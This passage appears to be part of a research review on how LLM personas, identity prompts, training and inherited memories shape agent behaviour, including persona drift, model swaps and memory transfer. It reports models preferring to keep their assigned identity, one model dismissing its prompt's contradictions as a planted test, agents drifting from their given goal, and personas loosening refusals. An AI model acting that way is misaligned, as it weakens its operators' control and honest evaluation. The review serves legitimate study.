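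Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, found a similar gap with a different method. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, such as being organised or taking financial risks. Each scenario offers two sensible courses of action, so a model cannot just pick the respectable one. Across nine models, how often a model chose the behaviour differed from its questionnaire score by 22.7 percentage points on average, and by at least 40 points in a fifth of cases. The gap was largest for acting rashly when upset, which models often chose less than their questionnaire scores suggested.

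### A habit traced to a reward

Differences between models show that training matters but don't identify which part of it is responsible. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one habit much further, explaining why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. This verbal tic is too small to count as a mode, but it shows how post-training can produce a recurring behaviour that nobody intended.

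Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI had noticed that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, a piece of identity text with instructions to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in all other responses.

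The prompt could explain some of this, but OpenAI also found a cause in training. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem. Training applied that reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit by reusing the model's own responses as examples. This is also feedback, but it acts on the weights across stages of training.

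OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. So OpenAI gave its coding tool Codex an instruction to avoid them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons".

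OpenAI does not report training a second copy of the model without the reward, which would confirm the cause. The evidence is still unusually detailed, and it complicates the contrast between weights and identity text. A persona that existed only in a prompt left a habit in the weights. The habit outlasted the persona, and OpenAI then tried to suppress it with another prompt. Spiritual bliss, another habit its developer did not intend, could have a similar origin.

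### Similar models and changeable ones

Models also have a lot in common. Lu and colleagues found that the roles fell in much the same order along the main direction in all three models, although a different company had trained each one. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Zhao and colleagues found low ICCs on most features, which means that two models differ little on those features compared with two runs of the same model.

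This counts against the idea that every model has a wholly distinct character, but it is compatible with the weights causing the behaviour. Models that learned from similar text should resemble one another, and Marks and colleagues add that text about earlier chatbots now influences the characters of newer ones. However, a shared mode, like the endless farewells in self-play, could equally come from a shared situation. Comparing models that all learned from similar text cannot show whether the text or the situation is responsible.

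The same weights produce different behaviour in different roles, which is a more serious difficulty for the weights account. Liu and colleagues put their scenarios to each model in four settings. They asked what it would do itself, what it would advise someone to do in everyday life, and what strategy it would recommend for a task, and they also had it carry out the task. Within one setting, a model's profile was very stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between two halves of the scenarios. Between settings, the correlation averaged 0.76 and fell as low as 0.37. The rate at which a model showed a typical pattern of behaviour varied by 23 percentage points across the four settings. A model may, for instance, advise more caution than it shows when it does the work.

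Liu and colleagues also changed these behaviours without changing the weights or the prompt. For each pattern, they gave a model pairs of rationales for opposite choices and averaged the difference in its activations. They call the result a *behavioural mode axis*. Their "mode" is a way of acting in a single situation, which is narrower than a pattern that lasts through a run. Across seven models, adding the axis to the activations raised the rate of one choice from 21% to 83%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 10%. Axes built from first-person choices also worked, somewhat less strongly, when the model was carrying out a task.

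In one scenario, the way the axis was built changed a model's stated reason for its choice but not the choice itself. The model had to decide what to do with six bags of mixed groceries, which it normally sorted. With either axis, it left the groceries in the bags. Its stated reason was that it liked to be spontaneous when the axis was built from rationales, and that it was not in the mood to unpack when the axis was built from final answers. Recording only the choice would have put both runs in the same category.

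The model had the same weights when it sorted the groceries as when it left them, so those weights could already produce both behaviours. Training had made sorting the default, but a fairly simple change to the activations overrode it. A prompt also changes the activations, by giving the model different text to process.

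## Can an identity written in the prompt set the mode?

Changing the persona in a prompt can alter behaviour far more than changing the model does. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a description of someone with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD. Each model wrote about a day at work in that person's voice, and three language models rated the stories for signs of ADHD without seeing the descriptions. Five psychologists who rated 20 of the stories largely agreed with these ratings. On a scale from 0 to 36, the average rating was 0.35 for the low persona, 15.6 for the moderate one and 20.0 for the high one. The persona accounted for 89.5% of the variance in the ratings, and the choice of model for 2.6%.

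These figures are the best available support for the view that identity text determines the mode. But a share of variance depends on what the experimenters vary, and these personas came from opposite ends of a scale. With two similar personas, the model's share would have been larger. The models also differed in how strongly they expressed the same persona. For the moderate persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories averaged 10.0 and GPT-5.1's averaged 18.6. The analysis has no term for an interaction between persona and model, so any interaction is counted as unexplained variance.

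The ratings also measure what the prompt asked for, and following an instruction is not enough to count as a mode. Each rating comes from a single story, so it cannot show whether the effect lasts through a run.

### Does an identity document act as an attractor?

Developers of persistent agents often assume that an identity document puts the model into a stable region of its possible behaviour. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vladimir Vasilenko used the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to look for such a region. The identity document in the study described an agent called YAR in 609 words, mostly in Russian. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases of it by hand and compared them with seven documents in the same format about other agents, such as a legal adviser and a fitness coach.

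The model read each document once. Vasilenko averaged the activations over all of a document's tokens at an early, a middle and a late layer, then measured the cosine distance between the documents' averages, which is 0 when they point in the same direction. At the late layer, two versions of the YAR document were 0.0070 apart on average, while a version of the YAR document and a document about another agent were 0.0221 apart, about three times as far.

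Vasilenko reports an effect size, Cohen's d, of about 1.9. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by a measure of spread, and values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. The usual formula uses the spread within each group, which gives 4.1 to 4.4 with the published figures. Vasilenko seems to have used the spread of all the distances together. That spread includes the gap between the averages, so d cannot exceed about 2.1 with these numbers of pairs.

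The choice of formula affects one of Vasilenko's conclusions. When Vasilenko kept only the first 512 tokens of each document, the reported effect rose to between 3.1 and 4.0. Vasilenko takes this as a sign that the early parts of the document carry most of the identity. But values above 2.1 must come from a different formula, most likely the usual one. If so, cutting the documents made the effect smaller.

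The clustering also appeared in a second model, Gemma 2 9B, but we should expect it with paraphrases of any text, because they share a meaning and language models represent similar meanings in similar ways. Vasilenko checked this by paraphrasing the description of a financial analyst, and those versions also clustered, at an average distance of 0.0084. The YAR versions were slightly closer together, perhaps because the YAR document was four times as long.

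Vasilenko also replaced the identity document with a scientific paper about YAR. At Llama's late layer, this moved the activations 65% of the way from the neutral prompt to the full identity document. An unrelated paper on protein folding moved them 55% of the way, so most of the movement came from reading a long document of any kind.

In all of these measurements, the model read each document and wrote nothing, so there was no process over time that could approach a state or return to one. Finding an attractor would require a disturbance test like Kaplanski's, run on an agent with the document in its prompt.

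The clusters also disappeared when Vasilenko used only the activation at a document's last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. The identity could still affect later output, because later tokens can attend to the whole document. But similarity between averaged activations is weak evidence of what an agent will do.

One small experiment did measure behaviour. Vasilenko computed the direction from the other agents' activations to YAR's and added it to Llama's activations, with no identity text in the prompt. The model then answered five questions, such as what it remembered from past conversations. Each answer scored 0 or 1 on each of five criteria, including continuity of memory and reference to its priorities, for a total of 0 to 5.

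| Condition | Average score (0–5) |
|---|---|
| No identity text | 1.40 |
| Direction added at strength 5 | 1.80 |
| Direction added at strength 10 | 1.40 |
| Direction added at strength 15 | 0.80 |
| Direction added at strength 20 | 0.40 |
| Full identity document in the prompt | 2.00 |

The test had only five questions, worth 25 points in total. Adding the direction gained at most two points, both on the memory criterion, and even the full document gained only three. On Gemma, the document appeared to lower the score from 1.20 to 0.80, but Vasilenko calls this result inconclusive. Gemma's chat format has no place for a system prompt, so Vasilenko had put the document in the user's message.

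### Which identities do models want to keep?

Researchers have also tested how strongly a model keeps an identity by offering it a different one. In one experiment, they gave each of 15 models a system prompt that defined its identity, then asked it to rate switching to each of several alternatives on a scale from −2 to +2. Some prompts told the model that it was its trained weights, or its character. Others were deliberately worse, such as a list of rules or a version of the "weights" identity that contradicted itself.

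| Identity on offer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | +0.59 |
| The same identity, paraphrased | +0.58 |
| The model's character | +0.58 |
| A professional role | −0.02 |
| Membership of a research programme | −0.81 |
| A list of rules | −0.96 |
| The "weights" identity with contradictions | −1.72 |

The paraphrase did as well as the original, so the models were responding to meaning rather than wording. They also preferred prompts that described their identity over prompts that only gave instructions.

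A second experiment gave 13 models either one of six coherent identities or a bare prompt that named the model and called it an AI assistant. The six identities ranged from a single conversation to the whole family of models across versions. When given one of the six, models rated it between 4.49 and 4.96 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, and ranked it first in 75–96% of trials. With the bare prompt, they preferred to switch 84% of the time, and 11 of the 13 gave "character" their highest rating.

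Models differed in how much the assigned identity mattered. In Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Max, the appeal of the offered identity explained 50–55% of the variation in ratings, whatever identity the model already had. In Grok 4.1 and o3, the identity already in the prompt explained 47–55%. GPT-5.2 had unusual preferences. When its prompt said it was the collective of all its running copies, it never ranked that identity first. The same text therefore keeps some models in an assigned identity much more reliably than others, as the interaction account predicts.

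The contradictory identity scored low, but a follow-up experiment shows that such identities can also last. The experiment used a contradictory version of each of the six identities and 12 different sets of alternatives, with 4,200 trials on five models. Every coherent identity was still more popular than its contradictory version. But when a contradictory identity was in the system prompt, models gave it the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second-highest in the other 12. Each set-up had seven options, so we would expect about seven first places if the current identity made no difference.

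GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for much of this, since each rated its current identity highest in every set-up. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions. Grok identified them in the alternatives but treated its own prompt as the baseline, and in one trial it said that prompt had none. Claude Opus 4.6 usually identified the contradictions in its own prompt but sometimes found a reason to keep its current identity. In one trial it called them productive, and in another it concluded that someone had planted them as a test and disregarded them.

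So an incoherent identity can be stable because the model evaluates alternatives from the standpoint of the identity it already has. Coherence matters more when the model evaluates an identity it does not have.

Each of these ratings is an opinion the model gave in a single reply, and the question included the statement that the model's system prompt defined its identity. A model could rate its persona 5 out of 5 and still stop acting like it after an hour of ordinary requests.

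### Does a persona last through a long conversation?

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In some conversations an interviewer asked about the character's life and tastes, and in others users asked for ordinary things, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The character description stayed in the system prompt throughout.

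The researchers then cut each conversation off at ten points, from before the first round to after the last, and asked the same test questions at each point. A character may show less in a recipe than in an interview, so using the same questions separates the effect of the conversation history from the effect of the question.

The personas faded in both kinds of conversation. The models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's known traits and towards the answers they gave with no persona, especially after ordinary requests. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used a program to find word combinations that distinguished answers given with a persona from answers given without one. By the end of the conversations, the program found 41% fewer of these combinations. Phrases typical of the characters became rarer, and phrases typical of the plain assistant, such as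 "As an AI", became more common.

Behaviour therefore fades towards the default character that post-training creates, and this affected safety too. At the start, models playing a character answered more harmful questions than the same models without one, but the difference had shrunk by the end. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, started to answer a question about causing pain at the start of the conversation but refused it after 102 rounds. However, well over half of the distinguishing patterns remained after a conversation longer than almost any real one, and the behaviour of larger models faded less.

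Ordinary requests weakened the personas faster than interviews did, even after Luz de Araujo and colleagues controlled for the number of tokens. The usual explanation for drift, that a longer conversation leaves less attention for the system prompt, cannot explain this difference, though length probably contributes to the drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) attributes the attention hypothesis to Li and colleagues, who had found substantial drift within eight rounds.

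Feedback explains the difference better. Wan and colleagues found that agents treat their own earlier responses as examples to imitate. An interview fills the context with in-character replies, which support the persona, while recipe requests fill it with replies that sound more like the ordinary assistant. On this reading, the identity text and the model's earlier replies both influence what it writes next, so the identity text has the most effect when those replies are consistent with it.

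In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found that a model can keep describing itself the same way while its behaviour shows less of the persona. The models talked with a neutral listener for 18 turns. Between turns 6 and 18, observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-ADHD persona and 2.4 for the moderate one, while the models' own questionnaire answers changed by no more than 0.2 points on average. GPT-5.1's expression of the high-ADHD persona fell by 5.5 points and Claude's by 1.6.

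Each observer rating covered the whole conversation so far, so the last one still included the early turns. The persona had probably faded more in the newest turns than these figures suggest. The stable questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model can take them from the persona description in its prompt. An operator who checks on an agent by asking it who it is could miss a change in what it does.

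The default character can also drift. In *ContextEcho*, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this drift in long coding sessions. They found that drift can help a model continue work that uses tools, but that in chat without tools it leads the model to break formatting rules and write longer output. A long-running agent may therefore move away from its default as well as towards it, depending on what fills its context.

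Fading matters particularly for AI companions, whose users expect the same character for months. *Best friends, not forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026), which *MicroVerse* (2026) cites, examines fading in these companions.

### What happens when the identity text disappears?

A software fault tested this unusually directly. In February 2026, when its user greeted it, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could reach the user on Discord. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected the "heartbeats", automatic messages that woke the agent at intervals to check for work. But the agent did not fail in any of 46 tests with the persona in place, including an exact replay of the incident.

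The fault lay in the software around the model, which put the persona into the system prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. The conversation history stayed, so Fraile Navarro could remove the identity text but keep the record of the agent having been Paul. In a failure, the agent answered the user with the code for a heartbeat, denied having access to Discord or treated Paul as someone else.

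| Persona in the system prompt | What came before the test message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 failed |
| On the first turn only | A conversation with a person, rich in references to the persona | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
| Restored for the test message | Heartbeats | 10 of 10 recovered |

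The text clearly had a causal effect, because removing it changed the behaviour and restoring it changed the behaviour back. Fraile Navarro also removed and restored it within a single conversation, and the agent returned to being Paul in all five cases. One heartbeat was enough for failure, and more heartbeats did not make it more likely, so the failure doesn't seem to come from a slow accumulation of feedback.

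The third row shows that a suitable history can replace missing identity text, at least for a while. But the row counts only visible failures, and an agent could behave normally even if its identity had changed. When the test message did not call the agent Paul, none of ten agents without the persona text showed an obvious problem, but all ten said they were Claude when asked directly. Contradicting a confused agent sometimes restored normal conversation, as it had in the original incident. Of 18 agents that seemed to recover this way, only one still spoke as Paul when asked who was talking, while all 17 agents that had kept the persona text did.

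Fraile Navarro suggests that the agents fell back on the model's trained identity. Evidence from long conversations fits this explanation, but the identity could also have come from the harness's instructions. In a check of the fault, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 when the persona disappeared. The remaining text belonged to the harness, and it also gave the identity as Claude. An experimenter would have to remove that text too to find out whether the weights or the instructions were responsible.

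The experiment also concerns who the agent says it is, not what it chooses to do. Identity text seems to control the agent's name firmly while it is in the prompt. It controls manner less firmly, since the personas in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study faded even with the description still in the prompt.

### Can training put the same persona into the weights?

Researchers have tried to move a persona from the prompt into a model's weights by *fine-tuning*, or further training on a small set of examples. They used an "awakened" persona from Reddit, whose prompt told the model that its purpose was to become and not to serve. They first trained GPT-4o on 224 conversations meant to make it receptive to the persona.

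The researchers then had the trained model choose how to copy its persona into a successor. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it specified which topics, behaviours and vocabulary the successor should learn. The two models wrote 50 conversations to match, and the researchers trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4o on these alone. They also trained Llama 3.3 70B on them.

To see what training had changed in the weights, the researchers removed the persona prompt and collected the same kind of switch ratings as before. The score is a model's rating of the awakened persona minus its average rating of six others.

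| Model, without the persona prompt | Preference for the persona |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −1.08 |
| GPT-4o after the researchers' 224 conversations | +0.88 |
| GPT-4o after the persona's own 50 conversations | +1.38 |
| Ordinary Llama | +0.25 |
| Llama after the same 50 conversations | +0.42 |

A preference that had depended on a prompt was now in GPT-4o's weights. Each score comes from only four trials, so the small rise in Llama could easily be noise.

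The researchers also tested whether the copies sounded like the original. The first trained model, with the persona prompt, was given 50 pairs of responses and had to pick out its own. When the other response came from the GPT-4o copy with the same prompt, it was right 58% of the time. This is not clearly better than guessing, but with only 50 pairs the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 71%. When the copy had no prompt, the model was right 98% of the time.

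The prompt evidently still supplied most of the recognisable voice. With the prompt but no extra training, GPT-4o produced responses that the judge mistook for its own in 39 of 50 cases. The test is also sensitive to how the question is worded. An earlier version of the instructions led the judge to favour exaggerated imitations, so the researchers rewrote them.

The same persona can therefore come partly from the prompt and partly from the weights. OpenAI's goblins are similar: a habit that training had encouraged under one persona prompt also appeared without that prompt. If an agent has a persistent fascination with its own becoming, its behaviour alone cannot show whether this comes from its files or its training.

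Training can also make a persona last longer when it is described only in the prompt, so how long it lasts depends partly on the model's weights. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for staying consistent while playing a patient, a student or a chat partner, which reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

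## Does behaviour survive when the model is replaced but identity and memory stay?

Operators replace an agent's model when the provider retires it or when a better or cheaper one appears. They usually load the old persona and memories into the new model and expect the same agent. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), which covers users in China, reports that an unchanged prompt could produce unfamiliar behaviour on a different model. Some users called the restored companion a copy or a stranger, while others felt that it had come back.

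### The same files on three models

Kang and colleagues tested whether an agent obeys workplace rules equally well after its model is swapped. They used three open-weight models from different developers: GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. The persona was an office assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable. Its memories showed it refusing a manager, checking a rule that "everyone else" supposedly ignored, and finishing its paperwork under time pressure.

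The 96 test items covered 12 regulated fields, four pressure conditions (one with no pressure) and two versions of the instructions. In each run, the agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose an option in a scenario and responded when someone challenged its choice. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the final choice complied with the rules.

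Each model completed the items in four conditions: with the persona and memories, with the same files in a fresh session, without the files, and with an added paragraph saying that the agent's backend had changed but its identity had not. All four conditions kept the task's own role and rules. There were five runs per item in each condition, or 5,760 runs in total. The table shows compliance after the challenge. The GLM and DeepSeek figures without the files are derived from the published effects.

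| Model | With persona and memories | Difference on repeating | Without them | Effect of the files (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 93.8% | 0.5 | 94.0% | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek | 94.5% | 0.2 | 93.3% | +1.2 |
| Gemma | 97.1% | 0.8 | 91.2% | +5.8 |

Swapping GLM and Gemma changed compliance by 3.3 points, and swapping DeepSeek and Gemma changed it by 2.5 points. Both changes exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but the 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek did not. Kang and colleagues conclude that whether an agent's identity survives a swap depends on the pair of models.

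The evidence for a difference is stronger for some pairs of models than for others. The difference between DeepSeek and Gemma is only weakly supported, because its 95% confidence interval starts at 0.1 points, just above zero, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The interval for GLM and DeepSeek runs from −1.8 to 3.5 points, so the difference between them could be as large as the one between GLM and Gemma.

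Giving the three models the same identity text and memory files did not make them more alike. It should have if those files determined behaviour. The models' scores were within 2.8 points of each other without the files and within 3.3 points with them. The files also reversed the models' order, moving Gemma from last place to first.

All these differences are small, partly because compliance was close to 100%. Violation rates differ more in relative terms. GLM broke the rules in 6.2% of runs and Gemma in 2.9%, so an operator who replaced Gemma with GLM would see about twice as many violations.

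Asking the agent would not have revealed the change, because every model scored at least 4 out of 5 for its stated commitment to the rules in every run, with or without the files. The paragraph about the backend had no significant effect for any model, with effects ranging from −1.4 to +1.5 points.

### The dominance test

Kang and colleagues also checked whether the new model with the files behaved more like the old agent or like itself without the files. Write b(M) for a model's compliance with the files and n(M) for its compliance without them. When model B replaces model A, the files dominate if

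|b(B) − b(A)| < |b(B) − n(B)|

Otherwise, the weights dominate.

When Gemma replaces GLM and keeps the files, the new agent is 3.3 points from the old agent and 5.8 from Gemma without the files, so the files influence its behaviour more than the weights do. When GLM replaces Gemma, the new agent is 3.3 points from the old agent but only 0.2 from GLM without the files, so the weights have more influence.

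Gemma complied less often without the files than GLM did with them, and adding the files raised its compliance rate to 3.3 points above GLM's. By Kang and colleagues' own criterion, the swap from GLM to Gemma changed the agent. The test shows that the files strongly affected Gemma, but not that they preserved the old agent's behaviour.

Whether the weights or the files have the larger effect can also depend on which model is being replaced. The files moved DeepSeek by 1.2 points, which is less than the gap between DeepSeek and Gemma but more than the 0.7-point gap between DeepSeek and GLM. So the weights have the larger effect when DeepSeek replaces Gemma, and the files do when it replaces GLM. The GLM result could easily be noise, because neither the 1.2-point shift nor the 0.7-point gap is distinguishable from zero.

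The effects of the files are more informative than the verdicts. The same identity text raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and left GLM's almost unchanged, an interaction of 6 points. A ceiling effect doesn't explain this, because GLM's compliance had room to rise by 6 points and did not rise. This is good evidence that an identity text's effect on compliance depends on the model.

We can't tell whether the persona or the memories helped Gemma, because Kang and colleagues always added and removed them together. Gemma improved most, by 10.0 points, when someone argued that a rule did not apply. It improved least, by 2.5 points, under pressure from a manager, although one of the memories described exactly that situation. These subgroups are small, but the results don't suggest that the agent simply copied the most similar memory.

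### When the old model wrote the history

When a real agent's model is replaced, the new model gets a record of what the previous one did. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model complete the first part of a series of linked shopping, travel-planning or web-search tasks. They then gave its full record to a second model, which finished the series.

They measured habits such as the length of search queries and how often the model mentioned checking its work. For each habit, they calculated how far the new model Y had shifted towards the old model X:

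π = (v_X→Y − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y)

Here v_X and v_Y are the old and new models' averages when each works from its own history, and v_X→Y is the new model's average after the swap. Suppose the old model's queries average ten words and the new model's average four. If the new model averages seven after the swap, π is 0.5, because seven is halfway between the two.

The new models tended to adopt the old models' habits. In the shopping tasks, the large model Qwen3.5-27B usually mentions budgets and verification more than the small Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the small model's history, it mentioned them almost as rarely as the small model normally does. The small model mentioned them more after inheriting the large one's history. Habits also passed between Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, so the effect does not require a big difference in ability. The effect was weaker in web search, where software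 compressed long histories.

Success rates moved in the same direction, with weak models doing better when they inherited a strong model's history and strong models doing worse when they inherited a weak one's. This held even when Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which the inherited history and the model's own history had the same successes and failures. The new model therefore seems to imitate the examples in the record, much as Wan and colleagues found that agents imitate their own earlier responses.

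The new model behaved more like itself when Choi and colleagues removed the old model's written reasoning from the record, and also when they instead replaced each past session with a summary. However, the effect of summaries on task completion depended on which model took over. When the large Qwen model took over from the small one, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full record and 29.9% with summaries. When the small model took over from the large one, it completed 28.6% with the full record and only 14.7% with summaries, which had probably left out useful information along with the habits.

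An operator can therefore preserve more of the old behaviour by keeping full transcripts than by summarising them. However, these are habits of working on assigned tasks, and what an agent chooses to do in its free time might not transfer in the same way.

A poor record can hold back a better model in other settings too. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) found that stronger models continuing work started by weaker ones recovered only 47% of the quality gap between the two for a pair of Claude models and 36% for a pair of GPT models. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found that changing the model for only the last turn of a conversation could move success rates by −8 to +13 percentage points.

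About 70% of the variation in Khraishi and colleagues' results came from two general properties: how much a model's earlier turns influence its successor, and how susceptible a model is to its predecessor's turns. The remaining 30% includes chance and anything specific to a particular pair. If this holds more widely, testing each model with a few partners could predict much of what happens in an untested swap.

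### Some models resist the record

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new model would also inherit an old model's mistakes, and found that susceptibility varied widely. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, but messages from stakeholders pressed them to reduce emissions. GPT-4o-mini gradually gave in to the pressure, while newer models that ran the task from the start kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps.

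Menon and colleagues then let the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when run alone, generally drifted further from the goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason first, usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out.

The prompt included the instruction to maximise profit throughout, so for some models the record of past behaviour outweighed that instruction. (Alisch and colleagues likewise found, with the model held fixed, that behaviour followed a transplanted memory rather than the persona the agent had kept.) But every new model inherited the same drifted run, along with its portfolio. In a related test, several models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental ones they already held, so some of what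 looks like an inherited goal may be a failure to undo earlier decisions.

### An exchange of histories

Szeider's ratings of inner experience come closest to a model swap between task-free agents. The scale ran from 1 (none) to 10 (the level of a mature human). Szeider gave each of the 18 histories to all six models, presenting it as the model's own past even if another model had written it. The table averages the 108 ratings over each model's three runs.

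| Model giving the rating | GPT-5's histories | o3's histories | Grok's histories | Opus's histories | Gemini's histories | Sonnet's histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Grok | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| Opus | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Gemini | 4.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
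| Sonnet | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 |

Different models gave ratings from 1 to 9 to the same history, the Gemini run in which the agent tried to predict its own actions. Ratings also varied with the history. Grok rated its own histories 1.0 and Sonnet's 9.3, whereas GPT-5 never averaged above 3.7 for any model's histories.

In the table, the model doing the rating accounts for about 49% of the variance between cells, and the source of the history for about 29%. The remaining 22% is a mixture of interaction and noise. So the weights influenced these ratings more than the text did, but neither determined them alone.

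These questionnaire answers are not evidence that any model has experiences, and Szeider does not claim they are. They also don't show whether a mode survives a swap, because the new model answered one question and then stopped. A direct test would be to give GPT-5 the history of one of Opus's philosophical runs and let it continue for another ten cycles. If it started a software project, its weights would have had more influence than the history.

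*What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?* (Strix, 2025) provides some informal evidence on task-free behaviour. Strix, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, describes tests in which different models were given similar persona text and left to run for about 30 steps. Llama-3.2-3B ended up repeating itself exactly. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model began by reflecting on its persona, "Prism", and then got stuck converting hours into minutes. Qwen3-Next-80B kept producing varied text.

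Strix attributes the difference to architecture, since Qwen3-Next sends each token through only part of its network. But the models also differ in training, and the tests involved few runs. The measure of repetition compares words, so it detects loops better than modes. The results still suggest that a persona cannot prevent every model from looping.

### Which memories can a new model use?

A memory can preserve behaviour only if the new model can use it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) compared four ways of storing the same 48 invented histories: the full transcript, searchable excerpts, notes written by a model, and a table of facts with a fixed structure. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered 160 questions about each history. The correct answers were random codes, so neither model could have learned them in training.

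The two formats that a model has to write gave opposite results.

| Memory | Llama answers | Qwen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed structure filled in by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed structure filled in by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |

With notes, accuracy depended mainly on which model had written them. Qwen lost 13.3 points when it was given Llama's notes, and Llama gained 9.9 when it was given Qwen's. With the fixed structure, accuracy depended only on which model read it. Goyal and Ray designed that structure to fit their invented histories, so real memories would probably fit it less well.

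The notes failed mostly because they left out necessary evidence. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of it and Llama's kept 64.5%. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style did not help, and a model working from the old notes alone could not restore them to 90% of the accuracy of its own notes. When Goyal and Ray supplied the original transcripts, Qwen reached that level for 34 of the 48 histories. Llama reached it for none because it always ran out of output space.

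Search can also fail during an upgrade, even if the stored text is intact. Goyal and Ray upgraded the embedding model used to search stored excerpts. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points when they converted every excerpt to the new embeddings, but by only 5.0 points when they converted half. The program reported no error, so an operator could easily mistake the shortfall for a flaw in the new language model.

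Other studies find that memories transfer imperfectly between models. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, but best with memories they had written themselves. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) trained an interface to adapt one model's memories for another, which improved answers to questions that require combining several facts.

All of these studies measure recall or task success. A format that preserves facts could still lose a behavioural mode. For example, a fixed structure might record a project's deadline but have no field for the agent's habit of checking everything twice. A full transcript contains examples of that habit, and Choi and colleagues' results suggest that a new model may imitate them.

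### Knowing an identity and acting on it

An agent can also recall its identity correctly without acting on it. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) built a benchmark, PAI-Bench, to test for this. They installed 16 invented identities on three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol). Each identity included a name, a mission, values, habits and a "parent" agent it descended from. The agents then answered 32 sets of questions in fresh conversations, with the identity file loaded each time.

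The agents had information about their identity available but generally used it only when the question called for it. They named their parent in all 48 direct answers, but in only one of 48 when asked to describe themselves and where they came from in four sentences. In a follow-up with eight identities, explicitly asking for the agent's name, parent and form of address for its collaborator raised the number of descriptions that included all three from none to seven.

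The three models differed much more in acting on an identity than in recalling it. On one set of eight identities, they scored 71–78% for recall and 56–80% for behaviour. On the other set, they scored 78–80% for recall and 56–83% for behaviour. The behaviour tests included choosing between two acceptable actions according to the agent's values.

The scores have limits. GPT-6 Astra did the main scoring, and Claude Opus 5 gave scores 12.5 points lower on average for the answers both models scored. The agents answered each question only once per identity, and all three models came from one developer. Zhao and Zhao did not run the final benchmark without an installed identity, so we can't tell how much the identity contributed to the behaviour score.

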